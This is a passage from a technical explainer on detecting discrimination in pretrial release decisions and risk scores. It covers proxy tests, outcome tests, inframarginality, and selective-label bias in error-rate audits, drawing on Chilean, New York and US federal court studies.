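Take immigrants and Chileans with identical files. Suppose that 30 percent of the immigrants and 20 percent of the Chileans have nobody local to vouch for them, and that 10 percent of the immigrants and 20 percent of the Chileans have an untreated addiction. Each factor raises the chance of misconduct by 30 points. Judges react much more strongly to the first, which lowers the chance of release by 50 points, than to the second, which lowers it by 10. The group differences are +0.1 and −0.1, so the omitted factors contribute

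misconduct: 0.3 × 0.1 + 0.3 × (−0.1) = 0

release: (−0.5) × 0.1 + (−0.1) × (−0.1) = −0.04

The misconduct regression gives a coefficient of zero, so the proxies pass the test, even though the two factors have lowered the immigrants' release rate by 4 percentage points relative to the Chileans'.

Whether those 4 points are an error depends on whom the auditor wants to compare. Suppose judges treat people with the same local ties and addiction alike, whatever their nationality. An auditor who compares people matched on both factors would find no disparity, so for that auditor the 4 points would be omitted-variable bias.

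An auditor who compares people with the same total risk would reach a different conclusion. Someone with no local ties and someone with an addiction are equally risky, but judges lower the first person's chance of release five times as much. Risk does not justify this larger penalty, which falls mostly on immigrants. If the two factors occur independently, then among people with exactly one of them, about 79 percent of immigrants and half of Chileans have no local ties. Immigrants in this group are 12 percentage points less likely to be released than equally risky Chileans. Under this standard, the 4 points are an unwarranted disparity.

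Arnold and colleagues derive a formula for New York that supports the second reading. When an analyst compares release rates without adjusting for risk, the omitted-variable bias, measured against their standard of equal misconduct potential, is

[μ(b) − μ(w)] × L

where μ(b) and μ(w) are the average misconduct potential of Black and white defendants. L measures how much more often judges release people without misconduct potential than people with it, averaged over the two groups. If the groups have the same average risk, the bias is zero, however many hidden factors produced that average. The same logic applies within a set of people who share a file. A zero coefficient is then enough, provided that the selection correction is right.

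Domínguez and colleagues also define discrimination by this standard, as a gap in release between people with equal misconduct potential. But their derivation of the test gives every hidden factor its own weight in the release decision, which amounts to comparing people factor by factor. Hidden factors that cancel out are a problem for that derivation but not for the definition, which only requires average risk to be equal.

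The Chilean controls don't include whether the police caught the defendant in the act. *Criminal case processing and cumulative disadvantage in Chile* (Rochow et al., 2025) finds that defendants caught this way are more likely to be detained before trial. Being caught in the act is a good indicator of how strong the evidence is, but it may be a poor predictor of whether someone will return to court. If immigrants are caught this way more often than Chileans with similar files, some of the 8.7 points could come from judges' reaction to it. Removing hearings that followed a summons probably already excluded many defendants who weren't caught in the act, so the remaining difference in how often the two groups were caught this way may be small.

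### Controls that hide the disparity

The proxy test is designed to find missing risk factors, so it cannot detect a control that should be left out. Suppose strict courts have release rates 10 percentage points lower than other courts, immigrants are 16 points more likely to appear in a strict court, and court type is unrelated to risk. Controlling for court type then shrinks the release gap between immigrants and other defendants by 0.1 × 0.16, or 1.6 points. The misconduct regression doesn't change, so the test result is the same with or without the control.

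The Chilean results fit this pattern. Adding court and year to the controls moves the misconduct coefficient from −1.2 to −0.8 points and the release gap from 10.3 to 8.7. An analyst using the usual significance rule would keep these controls, because −1.2 is borderline significant and −0.8 is not. That choice shrinks the estimated disparity, even though a negative coefficient gives no reason to think that the gap of 10.3 is too large.

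Domínguez and colleagues try to avoid this by using the smallest set of variables that removes omitted-variable bias. Strict courts may be strict because they see riskier people, which would be an argument for the court controls. There is some evidence for this, since comparing released defendants within the same court and year widens the misconduct gap between Chileans and immigrants from 5.0 to 7.6 points. Misconduct must therefore be about 2.6 points more common in the courts and years where immigrants' cases are concentrated. But the −1.2 estimate already compares the two groups across all courts, and in it immigrants are no riskier than Chileans with similar records, so the risk of other people in the same courthouse is a poor reason to detain immigrants.

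### Controlled and corrected gaps in New York

Arnold and colleagues estimated the release gap in New York with ordinary controls and again with their correction for hidden risk, which relies on differences between judges. Comparing the two estimates gives a rare chance to see how far ordinary controls can be trusted.

| Comparison in New York City | White release rate minus Black release rate |
|---|---|
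| Raw | 7.2 points |
| Within the same court and time | 6.8 points |
| Also controlling for criminal record, charge and other recorded facts | 5.2 points |
| Corrected for hidden risk, without those controls | 4.2 to 5.4 points |

The corrected range depends on how the researchers extrapolate the pattern across judges to a hypothetical judge who releases everyone. Domínguez and colleagues take the fact that 5.2 is close to this range as evidence that criminal record and type of crime do "a reasonably good job" of approximating misconduct potential.

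The agreement is partly a coincidence, though. When Arnold and colleagues add the controls to their lowest corrected estimate, it falls from 4.2 to 3.5 points, because some of the disparity operates through criminal records and charges. By this estimate, the controlled gap of 5.2 is about 1.7 points too high because the controls miss some risk, and 0.7 points too low because they hide some disparity. These errors partly offset each other, leaving a net error of 1 point. Against the highest corrected estimate of 5.4, the controlled gap is slightly too low. An auditor can't assume the errors will offset each other as much in another court.

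In New York, Arnold and colleagues estimate that average misconduct potential is 6.2 to 9.0 points higher for Black defendants than for white defendants, depending on the method, which accounts for 1.4 to 2.6 points of the release gap. Each point of difference in misconduct potential thus adds roughly 0.2 to 0.3 points to the gap. If Chilean judges distinguish risky from safe defendants about as well as New York judges do, even Model I's difference of 3 points would change the Chilean release gap by less than 1 point. A fairly large failure of the proxies would therefore have little effect on the Chilean results when disparity is judged by the standard of equal misconduct potential.

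### One risk score instead of many controls

Grossman, Nyarko and Goel, in *Racial bias as a multi-stage, multi-actor problem*, took another approach to included-variable bias. They studied 4,809 cases involving US citizens from ten years in one US federal district court. They first compared defendants with similar scores on a single measure of risk, the criminal history part of the Federal Pretrial Risk Assessment, without controlling for other facts about the defendant and the charge. They then repeated the comparison, controlling for all the recorded facts.

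The court released 73 percent of white defendants before trial, 52 percent of Hispanic defendants and 48 percent of Black defendants. Among defendants with similar scores, Hispanic defendants were 6 percentage points less likely to be released than white defendants. The gap was 4 points with all the controls. Black and white defendants with similar scores had about the same release rates.

Looking only at the final outcome would have hidden where the disparity began. At the first hearing, Hispanic defendants were 13 percentage points less likely to be released than white defendants with similar scores, and the study found no significant gaps in later decisions. Federal prosecutors largely determine the result of the first hearing. When they requested detention, the defendant stayed in custody until a second hearing 98 percent of the time. They requested it 12 percentage points more often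 for Hispanic defendants than for white defendants with similar scores.

Part of the reason is a law that entitles prosecutors to a detention hearing for certain charges, including serious drug offenses. Hispanic defendants were 15 points more likely to face such a charge than white defendants with similar scores. Controlling for this entitlement cut the 12-point gap to 7, and controlling for everything cut it to 3. Grossman and colleagues think the entitlement is only loosely connected to risk and that those controls therefore hide a real disparity. The Chilean proxies include the type of crime, which could have a similar effect. Drug offenses make up 21 percent of immigrants' cases and 12 percent of Chileans'. If judges are stricter about drug charges than the risk justifies, controlling for those charges hides part of the disparity, and the proxy test would not reveal it.

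Grossman and colleagues also define equal risk differently. They compare people whose risk looked the same on the information available at the time of the decision, while Arnold and colleagues compare people who would behave the same way if released. Releasing everyone below some level of estimated risk meets the first standard but generally fails the second. Grossman and colleagues consider their standard closer to legal doctrine because courts have accepted policies that rank people by estimated risk. The cancelling factors in the Chilean example count as a disparity under both standards because judges treated equally risky people differently.

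The federal study lacks outcomes for detained defendants and applies no selection correction. Instead, the researchers repeated the analysis with the full federal score, the PSA, and their own model, which they trained on released defendants using all the recorded risk factors. The results were similar, and the gaps were larger with their own model. The findings therefore don't depend on one scoring formula. But the PSA and the new model were both built on data from released defendants, so their agreement is weak evidence about detained defendants.

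Grossman and colleagues acknowledge that prosecutors and judges may know things that no score includes, such as gang membership, but argue that this extra information probably does not explain the whole gap because risk tools usually predict better than unaided professionals. That is reasonable, but a judge or prosecutor who predicts worse on average can still know something important about a particular group of defendants.

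Adding the Chilean test would not have settled the question. Only about 8 percent of the released federal defendants missed court, were arrested again or had their release revoked. With roughly 620 released Hispanic defendants and 1,390 released white defendants, a simple comparison of their misconduct rates would have a margin of error of about 2.6 percentage points. Hidden risk would have to raise misconduct by about a third before this comparison could begin to detect it reliably.

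The researchers allowed for hidden risk when they estimated the effects of releasing more people. They estimated that releasing everyone with a criminal history score of 4 or lower would free about 750 more defendants and lead to about 100 more violations. When they multiplied the newly released defendants' odds of a violation by ten, the estimate rose to about 350 more violations. But they used the same multiplier for every group, so this exercise does not test whether hidden risk explains the gap between Hispanic and white defendants.

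## Can misconduct among released defendants reveal biased decisions?

In the Chilean proxy test, a difference in misconduct between immigrants and Chileans with the same file counts against the proxies. Economists have long used the same kind of difference as evidence about the decisions themselves, in what is called the *outcome test*. Gary Becker introduced it in work published in 1957 and 1993, and one of his examples was mortgage lending. If a bank earns more on its loans to Black applicants than on its loans to white applicants, it has probably given up profit to discriminate, by turning away Black applicants who were as good a risk as the white applicants it accepted.

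Suppose a bail judge estimates each defendant's risk of misconduct and releases everyone whose risk is at or below a cutoff t. The marginal defendants are those whose risk is exactly t. If t is 30 percent, about 30 percent of them will commit misconduct if released, so their misconduct rate reveals the judge's cutoff. If the judge uses the same cutoff for everyone, marginal defendants will commit misconduct at the same rate in every group. If the rate is 30 percent for marginal white defendants and 20 percent for marginal Black defendants, the judge is requiring Black defendants to be 10 percentage points less risky to be released.

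The outcome test appeals to researchers because it needs no outcomes for detained people and no list of risk proxies, but it doesn't reveal the judge's motive. A judge who applies a 30 percent cutoff to everyone but overestimates Black defendants' risk by 10 percentage points will release them only up to a true risk of 20 percent. *An Observational Implementation of the Outcome Test* (Grau and Vergara, 2021) counts both hostility and mistaken beliefs as prejudice because both shift this effective cutoff.

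### Why average misconduct misleads

Case files show which defendants were released, but not which of them the judge nearly detained. Comparing groups by the misconduct of all their released defendants can give the wrong answer about bias, even when the judge estimates risk correctly.

| Risk of misconduct | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 70 | 20 |
| 20% | 10 | 20 |
| 30% | 10 | 30 |
| 50% | 10 | 30 |

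With a cutoff of 30 percent for both groups, the judge releases 90 people from A, of whom 12 commit misconduct (13 percent), and 70 from B, of whom 15 do (21 percent). An analyst who compares these averages will conclude that the judge is stricter with A, although the cutoff is the same.

If the judge now discriminates against B by releasing only members whose risk is 20 percent or less, 40 people from B go free and 6 of them (15 percent) commit misconduct. That is still more than A's 13 percent, so the analyst will again conclude that the judge is biased against A. Economists call this problem *inframarginality* because the averages include people far from the margin, whose risk does not depend on where the cutoff lies.

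One response is to estimate the cutoffs and the risk distributions together, as *The Problem of Infra-Marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination* (2016) does with the threshold test. But the data alone do not determine the answer, and Gaebler and Goel (2024), in *A Simple, Statistically Robust Test of Discrimination*, object that the threshold test is sensitive to the exact form of the model. Other researchers have looked for settings where averages are good enough, for ways to find the marginal defendants, or for a conclusion that does not require finding them.

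### Using averages anyway

In a 2001 study of police car searches, Knowles, Persico and Todd argued that average outcomes can reveal bias when people respond to the chance of being caught. In their model, drivers who face more searches carry less contraband, until all drivers of the same race are equally likely to carry it. The average driver is then as likely to carry contraband as the marginal driver. The economists found that searches of white and Black drivers turned up contraband equally often, and concluded that the police were not racially biased.

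Nothing similar makes all defendants in a bail court equally risky. In the Chilean data, 29 percent of all released defendants commit misconduct, compared with 37 percent of those who seemed closest to detention. Domínguez and colleagues still report the test on averages as a starting point. Released immigrants are 5.0 percentage points less likely than released Chileans to commit misconduct, with a standard error of 0.7. If this gap is read as an outcome test, it means that judges hold immigrants to a cutoff about 5 points stricter. But immigrants' cleaner records can account for the whole gap, so it could appear even if judges applied the same cutoff to both groups.

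### Using differences between judges

*Racial Bias in Bail Decisions* (Arnold, Dobbie and Yang, 2017) estimates misconduct among defendants at the margin of release by comparing strict and lenient judges in Miami and Philadelphia, where chance largely determines which judge hears a case. Suppose two judges each see 100 similar defendants. The strict judge releases 60, of whom 18 commit misconduct, and the lenient judge releases 70, of whom 21 do. The 10 extra people account for 3 extra cases, so misconduct at this margin is 30 percent. Repeating the calculation for each race gives two rates to compare.

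The method assumes that the lenient judge would release everyone the strict judge would. It also needs enough judges for their leniency to vary almost continuously, because a large gap between two judges covers defendants with a range of risks rather than those at a single margin. Arnold, Dobbie and Yang estimate that the resulting error is under 1.1 percentage points. The calculation must also weight the judges in the same way for both races, which it does if the probability of release rises linearly with leniency, as it seems to in their data.

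Arnold, Dobbie and Yang find that marginal white defendants are 19.8 percentage points more likely to be rearrested before their case ends than marginal Black defendants. Simple averages in the same data suggest, if anything, bias against white defendants. The gap at the margin is larger for inexperienced and part-time judges, and it appears for both white and Black judges. They take this pattern as a sign of exaggerated stereotypes more than hostility.

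This approach fails for small groups. Grau and Vergara applied it to the Mapuche, Chile's largest Indigenous group, and estimated a misconduct rate at the margin of 1,269 percent for defendants who described themselves as Mapuche, with a standard error of 14,100 points. The estimate for everyone else was a plausible 36 percent. They also rejected the assumption that lenient judges release everyone whom strict judges would.

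### Predicting who was close to detention

Grau and Vergara therefore devised the prediction-based outcome test, which does not rely on random assignment. The analyst first uses the files of all defendants to estimate each person's chance of release, then ranks the released defendants by that chance and labels the bottom 5 or 10 percent as marginal. Someone released despite an estimated 30 percent chance, for example, was probably close to being detained. The analyst then compares misconduct between groups among these marginal defendants.

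The ranking works only if recorded facts and factors only the judge sees affect the release decision separately, so that an earlier missed hearing never helps one defendant and hurts another. The influence of the unrecorded factors also must not vary more among defendants who look far from the margin than among those who look near it. Missing variables do less damage here than in a regression of release on group, because the analyst only needs to know who was close to detention, not why.

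The researchers identified Mapuche defendants by surname, self-description or both. The table shows the misconduct rate among Mapuche defendants minus the rate among non-Mapuche defendants, in percentage points.

| How the files identify Mapuche defendants | All released | Closest 10% to detention | 95 percent interval for the closest 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one Mapuche surname | −2.3 | −4.3 | −5.7 to −2.6 |
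| Two Mapuche surnames | −5.9 | −16.0 | −20.0 to −11.6 |
| Self-description | −2.6 | −4.0 | −7.9 to −0.1 |

In every version of the test, marginal Mapuche defendants are between 3 and 16 points less likely to commit misconduct than marginal non-Mapuche defendants, so judges seem to hold them to a stricter cutoff. Grau and Vergara suggest that the gap is largest for people with two Mapuche surnames because their ethnicity is easiest to recognize, though the marginal set includes only 497 such people. Between a third and a half of the gap arises because Mapuche defendants tend to appear before stricter courts. The gap is also larger among people from poorer municipalities (5.1 points) than among those from richer ones (1.4 points).

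The same test on immigrants gives a gap of −7.4 points, with a standard error of 1.6. Domínguez and colleagues conclude that accurate predictions about immigrants cannot fully explain the release gap, and that stereotypes or hostility must play a part.

The ranking depends on the quality of the release model, and a weak model makes the "marginal" set closer to a random sample of released people. Grau and Vergara report that their model classifies at least 85 percent of cases correctly, but predicting release for every defendant would be right about 84 percent of the time. When they simulated errors in the ranking, the gap stayed negative in every simulation except under the self-description measure. For immigrants, Domínguez and colleagues left out one variable at a time and checked whether the ranking still picked out the same kinds of people. The rank correlation was at least 0.96 for 13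 of the 14 variables but fell to 0.43 without the severity of the current charge. If judges rely as heavily on something missing from the files, such as the strength of the evidence, as they do on charge severity, the ranking could be badly wrong.

The immigrant result of −7.4 points is also partly the 8.7-point release gap measured in another way. The model that predicts release includes immigrant status, and being an immigrant lowers the predicted chance of release. As a result, 17 percent of released immigrants are in the marginal set, compared with 10 percent of released Chileans, and an immigrant can be in that set with a less worrying file. If the files predict misconduct equally well in both groups, as the proxy test suggests, marginal immigrants will almost automatically have less misconduct than marginal Chileans.

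### Combining two rates

Gaebler and Goel compare each group's release rate and the misconduct rate among its released members, without trying to find the margin. They show that, if one condition holds, a group with both a lower release rate and a lower misconduct rate than another faces a stricter cutoff for release.

The condition, which statisticians call the monotone likelihood ratio property, is that one group's share of the people at each level of estimated risk either never falls or never rises as risk increases. It holds in the table of invented defendants, where group B makes up 22 percent of the people with a 10 percent risk, 67 percent at the next level, and 75 percent at each of the two highest levels.

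To prove this, suppose the judge is not stricter with B. If B is the safer group, the judge will release its members at least as often as A's. If B is the riskier group, its released members will commit misconduct at least as often as A's. Either way, B cannot have both the lower release rate and the lower misconduct rate, so if it has both, its cutoff must be stricter.

However, the test is often inconclusive. In the invented example, when the judge releases members of B only up to a 20 percent risk, B has a lower release rate but a higher misconduct rate than A. The test then doesn't wrongly find bias against A, but it misses the discrimination against B. It detects that bias only when the judge releases no one from B with a risk above 10 percent, which lowers B's misconduct rate to 10 percent, below A's. The test also doesn't measure the difference between the two groups' cutoffs.

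Gaebler and Goel checked how often the condition holds in lending, law school admissions, police searches and the COMPAS risk scores of defendants awaiting court proceedings. It held approximately in all four. In simulations based on these data, when the test gave a result, its direction was nearly always correct. These checks estimated risk from incomplete outcomes and files, so they are weaker evidence about courts than about the simulations. Applied to 2.8 million police stops by 56 California agencies in 2022, the test indicated discrimination in searches of Black people by 33 agencies and of Hispanic people by 32.

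In the Chilean data, immigrants have a lower release rate and a lower misconduct rate than Chileans, which suggests that judges apply a stricter cutoff to them. The condition may fail, because judges know less about immigrants and so are worse at telling risky ones from safe ones. But if judges used the same cutoff for both groups, this would probably lead them to release more immigrants, including more who go on to commit misconduct, the opposite of the pattern in the data.

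The comparison is inconclusive for the Mapuche. Judges release 85 to 87 percent of Mapuche defendants, depending on the definition, and 84 percent of others, while released Mapuche defendants have a lower misconduct rate. This pattern could arise if Mapuche defendants are lower-risk and judges apply the same cutoff to them as to others, or a slightly stricter one. The finding of prejudice against the Mapuche therefore rests on the prediction-based ranking.

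### When judges weigh more than risk

All of these methods try to measure misconduct at the margin, directly or indirectly. Canay, Mogstad and Mountjoy (2020), in *On the Use of Outcome Tests for Detecting Bias in Decision Making*, show that if judges weigh anything besides the risk of misconduct, even an analyst who knew misconduct at the margin perfectly might be unable to conclude anything about bias.

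Suppose a judge wants to keep parents of young children out of jail, and so releases parents up to a risk of 40 percent and everyone else up to 20 percent, whatever their race. If three quarters of marginal white defendants but only one quarter of marginal Black defendants are parents, their misconduct rates will be 35 percent and 25 percent. The test will show a 10-point bias against Black defendants, although the judge applies the same two cutoffs to both races. If the judge instead lowered both cutoffs by 10 points for white defendants only, and the mix of parents stayed the same, the white rate would fall to 25 percent. The judge would then pass the test while discriminating against white defendants.

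A gap at the margin can arise even if both groups contain the same number of parents, as long as parents in one group are more often close to their cutoff. Canay and colleagues prove that this gap can be positive, negative or zero whether the judge is unbiased, biased against Black defendants or biased against white defendants.

The problem goes away if each judge has a single cutoff for each group, and that cutoff does not depend on anything else about the defendant that the analyst cannot see. The gap in marginal misconduct then equals the gap between the two cutoffs. But the cutoffs may differ because of the judge's tastes, mistaken predictions or views about the drawbacks of detention, and the test cannot distinguish these causes.

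Bail judges often weigh more than the chance of misconduct. Most US jurisdictions tell them to consider how serious it might be, whereas the tests count a missed hearing and an attack on a witness equally. In Chile, the law also lets judges detain someone to help the investigation. If judges do this more often in drug cases, which are more common among immigrants, they will detain some low-risk immigrants for a lawful reason, and the marginal immigrants they release will have an unusually low misconduct rate. Some of the 7.4 points may come from this.

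Grau and Vergara defend a broader definition of prejudice, based on average cutoffs. If judges ignore ethnicity but are harsher toward people from neighborhoods where the Mapuche live, the Mapuche still go to jail more often for reasons unrelated to their risk. This is a good defense when the extra factor has no legal basis, but it doesn't cover factors that the law tells judges to consider.

Hull (2021), in *What Marginal Outcome Tests Can Tell Us About Racially Biased Decision-Making*, makes the narrower claim that a gap at the margin can show that a judge is not ranking defendants by an accurate prediction of the outcome the law names, whatever information the judge has. This conclusion is correct in the example with parents, where the judge is not ranking defendants by risk alone. The data cannot settle whether that is wrong, because the answer depends on what the law allows. A summary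 from the Becker Friedman Institute adds that the cause could be false beliefs or systematic mistakes, not racial hostility.

Hull also shows that changes in marginal misconduct as judges release more people can sometimes rule out hostility alone as the explanation. A judge who ranked people correctly but held one group to a stricter cutoff would reach riskier people with each additional release. If the additional people are no riskier, the judge's predictions must be inaccurate.

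Passing the outcome test doesn't clear a judge either. A judge can apply the same risk cutoff to everyone but detain more members of one group because the judge correctly predicts that they are riskier on average. Two people with the same misconduct potential can then face different chances of release because of their race, which is an unwarranted disparity. Arnold and colleagues find both this kind of accurate generalization and racial bias in New York, and they warn that outcome tests cannot rule out every violation of US discrimination law.

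### One gap, three explanations

Suppose that, among released defendants with the same risk score, 30 percent of Chileans and 20 percent of immigrants commit misconduct. An economist running an outcome test would suspect that immigrants face a stricter cutoff. Someone checking proxies would suspect that the files lack a relevant fact, and someone auditing the score would suspect that it exaggerates immigrants' risk.

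The numbers fit all three explanations. A stricter cutoff for immigrants, for example, could produce the gap. Suppose each group has 100 people with this score, 60 with a true risk of 10 percent and 40 with a true risk of 60 percent, so the overall rate is 30 percent in both groups. Judges can tell lower-risk from higher-risk defendants at the hearing. They release all the Chileans, but only the 60 lower-risk immigrants and 15 of the higher-risk ones. Among those 75 immigrants, 15 commit misconduct, or 20 percent, compared with 30 percent of the Chileans. The score is perfectly calibrated, so the gap comes entirely from the judges' decisions.

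| Explanation | Rate if judges released every immigrant with this score | What it takes for granted |
|---|---|---|
| Judges have a stricter cutoff for immigrants | 30% | The files and the score capture risk equally well in both groups |
| The files lack a fact that makes immigrants safer | 20% | Judges treat the groups alike, and the score gives the right points to the facts it uses |
| The score gives the wrong points to recorded facts | 20% | Judges treat the groups alike, and the files hold every fact behind the gap |

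The remedy also depends on the cause of the gap, and could be changing how judges decide, collecting new information, or changing the score's points. Choosing the wrong one could do harm. For example, if judges cause the gap, lowering immigrants' scores would make a calibrated score understate their risk.

Stricter screening and an unseen foreign record would push immigrants' misconduct rate in opposite directions, so their effects can also offset each other. The near-zero result of the Chilean proxy test is therefore evidence against a missing fact only if the test's selection correction worked.

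### When the cutoff is known

An algorithm would remove much of this ambiguity if it made the release decisions. For example, a court might release everyone who scores 3 or lower on a six-point scale and detain everyone else, without exceptions. The defendants who score 3 would be the marginal ones, so nobody would have to estimate who they are. All of them would be released, so the court could record whether each one commits misconduct, and no judge would have picked the safer ones.

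If 24 percent of group A's members with a score of 3 commit misconduct and 18 percent of group B's do, the cause must be prediction error, because both groups get the same score even though B's risk is 6 percentage points lower. The cause cannot be a stricter written cutoff for B, since the rule is the same for both groups, or a judge's sympathy for parents. At a known cutoff, this error appears in the outcome test as an effective cutoff 6 percentage points stricter for B, and the same error appears in a calibration audit as miscalibration at a score of 3.

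The auditor still has to compare people at the cutoff. Comparing everyone with a score from 1 to 3 would reintroduce inframarginality, because the groups may have different mixes of 1s, 2s and 3s. A gap at 3 does not show whether the score is missing facts or assigns the wrong points, but refitting it on the recorded facts would help distinguish the two.

Equal rates at the cutoff would not prove that the score is fair. A calibrated score can still have unequal error rates, and it may be calibrated because it ignores useful information. Gaebler and Goel mention redlining, in which lenders sought to deny loans to racial minorities by ignoring signs that individual applicants were creditworthy. A bail score based only on neighborhood could be accurate on average for each neighborhood and still lead to the detention of many safe people who live in high-risk ones.

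In courts that use the PSA, a score of 3 leads at most to a recommendation, and the judge decides. Judges detain some people with a 3 and may choose them differently in the two groups, so a stricter cutoff for one group is again a possible explanation. How much this matters depends on how often judges detain people with that score. If they release 95 of every 100 people with a 3 in each group, the missing outcomes are too few to erase the 6-point gap, whatever the detained people would have done. If they release only 80, the missing outcomes could reverse it.

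## What do released defendants show about a score's group disparities?

Comparing everyone who scores 3 audits a risk score at a single value. To check all the values at once, an auditor can take the Chilean misconduct regression and put the score where Domínguez and colleagues had criminal record and type of crime. Using released defendants only, the regression is

Y = a + bS + cG + d(S × G) + error

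S is the score, and G is 1 for people in group B and 0 for people in group A. With each point of the score, the misconduct rate rises by b in group A and by b + d in group B. The coefficient c is the difference between the groups' rates when the score is zero. If c and d are both zero, people with the same score have the same misconduct rate in both groups, so testing whether they are zero is a test of calibration. Researchers who validate risk tools usually call it a test of *predictive bias* or *differential prediction*. They tend to use a logistic regression, which predicts the log odds of misconduct instead of the probability, but they interpret the coefficients in much the same way.

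This test is weaker than the Chilean one in two ways. The Chilean regression's weights on the recorded facts were fitted to predict misconduct as well as possible, so a leftover group difference suggested that a fact was missing. A score's designers have already fixed the points, so a leftover difference may only mean that the points are wrong. The Chilean researchers also corrected for released defendants not being a random sample, which validation studies of deployed scores generally don't do.

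The regression also says nothing direct about error rates, even with perfect data. It estimates p(s), the misconduct rate among people with score s. The error rates depend just as much on n(s), the number of people in the group who have that score:

TPR = [sum of n(s) × p(s) over flagged scores] / [sum of n(s) × p(s) over all scores]

The false positive rate has the same form, with 1 − p(s) in place of p(s). This is why a calibrated score can have different error rates for different groups. Detention makes the problem worse because it changes how many people at each score remain in the data.

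### Two identical groups with different release rates

Groups A and B have 1,000 defendants each, and the score performs identically in both. In each group it flags 400 people as high risk, of whom 50 percent would commit misconduct if released, and gives the other 600 a low score, of whom 20 percent would. The score therefore flags 200 of the 320 people in each group who would commit misconduct, a true positive rate of 62.5 percent, and 200 of the 680 who would not, a false positive rate of 29.4 percent.

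Judges release all the low scorers. They also release 200 flagged defendants from group A and 100 from group B, choosing at random within each group.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged people released | 200 | 100 |
| Misconduct among them | 100 (50%) | 50 (50%) |
| Low scorers released | 600 | 600 |
| Misconduct among them | 120 (20%) | 120 (20%) |
| True positive rate, released only | 45.5% | 29.4% |
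| False positive rate, released only | 17.2% | 9.4% |

The regression audit gives the right answer because it compares people with the same score, among whom release was random. With S = 1 for a flagged person and 0 for anyone else, it returns a = 0.20, b = 0.30, and zero for both c and d.

The error rates are wrong because they are calculated from the outcome rather than the score. The true positive rate is the share of people who committed misconduct who had been flagged. Detention removes flagged people from this calculation but no low scorers, and it removes more flagged people from group B than from group A. Among released people who commit misconduct, 100 of 220 in group A were flagged, compared with 50 of 170 in group B.

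An auditor who trusts these numbers will conclude that the score is harsher on group A, because it seems to flag law-abiding members of A almost twice as often as those of B. But judges detain members of B more often. The more flagged people judges detain in a group, the more lenient the score appears toward that group. If judges detained every flagged person, both groups' measured false positive rates would be zero.

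Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels*, prove a general version of this for decisions such as lending, where a lender sees repayment only from people who got a loan. For all three fairness measures they study, a gap of zero among accepted applicants does not guarantee a gap of zero among all applicants. One measure compares creditworthy people's chance of approval across groups. Among approved applicants that chance is always 100 percent, so the gap is always zero.

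If judges still release 100 of B's flagged defendants but pick the safest ones, of whom only 30 percent commit misconduct, the regression gives d = −0.20. This means that flagged members of B are 20 points less likely to commit misconduct than flagged members of A. With a standard error of about 6 points, the gap looks far too large to be chance, which naturally suggests that the score exaggerates B's risk.

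Half of B's flagged members would commit misconduct if released, the same share as in A. But most of those who would are in jail, where they make up 170 of the 300 people detained. Skilled selection of whom to detain can also hide a real fault in the score, as in the Chilean test.

### Counting each released person more than once

Analysts usually correct for this kind of missing data with *inverse probability weighting*. They estimate each person's chance of release and weight each released person by one divided by that chance. Half of A's flagged members are released, so each released member counts as two people. A quarter of B's are released, so each counts as four. All low scorers are released, so each counts once.

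Weighting gives exact results when judges choose at random whom to release. In group B, the 50 released flagged people who commit misconduct count as 200, and so do the 50 who do not. The true positive rate is then 200 / (200 + 120), or 62.5 percent, and the false positive rate is 200 / (200 + 480), or 29.4 percent. Group A has the same rates. An auditor could also calculate them without weights, using the misconduct rate at each score among released defendants and the number of people at each score in the full files.

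When judges pick B's safest 100, the same weights fail.

| Group B, judges release the safest | Released only | Weighted | Truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misconduct rate among the flagged | 30% | 30% | 50% |
| True positive rate | 20.0% | 50.0% | 62.5% |
| False positive rate | 12.7% | 36.8% | 29.4% |

Weighting doesn't change the misconduct rate among flagged defendants, because it multiplies everyone in that set by four. It moves the true positive rate most of the way to its true value but pushes the false positive rate past its true value. As a result, B's false positive rate, which appeared lower than A's before weighting, now appears higher, although the two groups' true rates are equal.

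The size of the damage follows from a formula that Valdrighi and colleagues derive for auditors who fill in missing outcomes with predictions. When the quantity of interest is the difference between two groups' overall rates, the error in it is

r(B) × e(B) − r(A) × e(A)

where r is the share of a group whose outcomes are missing and e is the average prediction error for those people. Weighting by score amounts to predicting that B's 300 detained members have a misconduct rate of 30 percent, when the truth is about 57 percent. That is an error of −27 points for 30 percent of the group, or −8 points overall. For A the error is zero. The auditor therefore estimates that 24 percent of B would commit misconduct, instead of 32 percent, and finds an 8-point difference in risk between two groups that have none.

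Better weights can help if the judges' reasons are in the file. Suppose 100 of B's flagged members have a steady job on record and a misconduct rate of 20 percent, while the other 300 have no job and a rate of 60 percent. Judges release 75 of those with jobs and 25 of those without, choosing at random within each set. Fifteen people from each set commit misconduct, so the rate among those released is 30 percent, as before. But the auditor can now base the weights on the job as well as the score. Each released person with a job counts 100/75 times and each one without counts 300/25 = 12 times, so the weighted total is 20 + 180 = 200, which is correct.

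Weighting makes the estimate less precise because 25 people now represent 300. If 12 of them had committed misconduct by chance instead of 15, the estimate for that set would drop from 180 to 144. If judges released nobody without a job, weighting could not estimate misconduct among defendants without jobs.

All of this depends on the assumption, stated by Valdrighi and colleagues, that the decision carries no further information about the outcome once the analyst knows a person's recorded features and group. In their setting, an algorithm makes the decisions from those same features, so the assumption is true by design. Bail judges, however, also act on information that is not in the files. If the job comes up only at the hearing, weights built from the files cannot recover the missing 80 cases of misconduct.

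### Equalizing error rates with released-only data

A court might respond to an apparent disparity by adjusting the score. A common adjustment in machine learning sets a different cutoff for each group so that an error rate is equal across groups. *Residual Unfairness in Fair Machine Learning from Prejudiced Data* (Kallus and Zhou, 2018) studies this adjustment when its data come only from people whom earlier decisions let through.

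In the version of the 1,000-defendant example where judges choose at random, the released-only false positive rates are 17.2 percent for A and 9.4 percent for B. To equalize them, the agency flags 50 more of B's low scorers, 10 of whom would commit misconduct and 40 of whom would not. B's rate among the released rises to 90 / 530, or 17 percent, and the score passes the agency's audit. But among all defendants, both groups had a false positive rate of 29.4 percent before the change, and B's is now 35.3 percent. The agency has created a disparity against the group that judges were already detaining more.

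Kallus and Zhou call the disparity that remains after such an adjustment *residual unfairness*. They prove that it equals the difference between the two groups' changes in error rate when the analyst goes from the selected data to the whole population. Here B's false positive rate changes by about 18 points and A's by about 12, which leaves the 6-point gap. They also prove that, under certain conditions, this unfairness falls on the same group that the earlier decisions disadvantaged, which they describe as "bias in, bias out."

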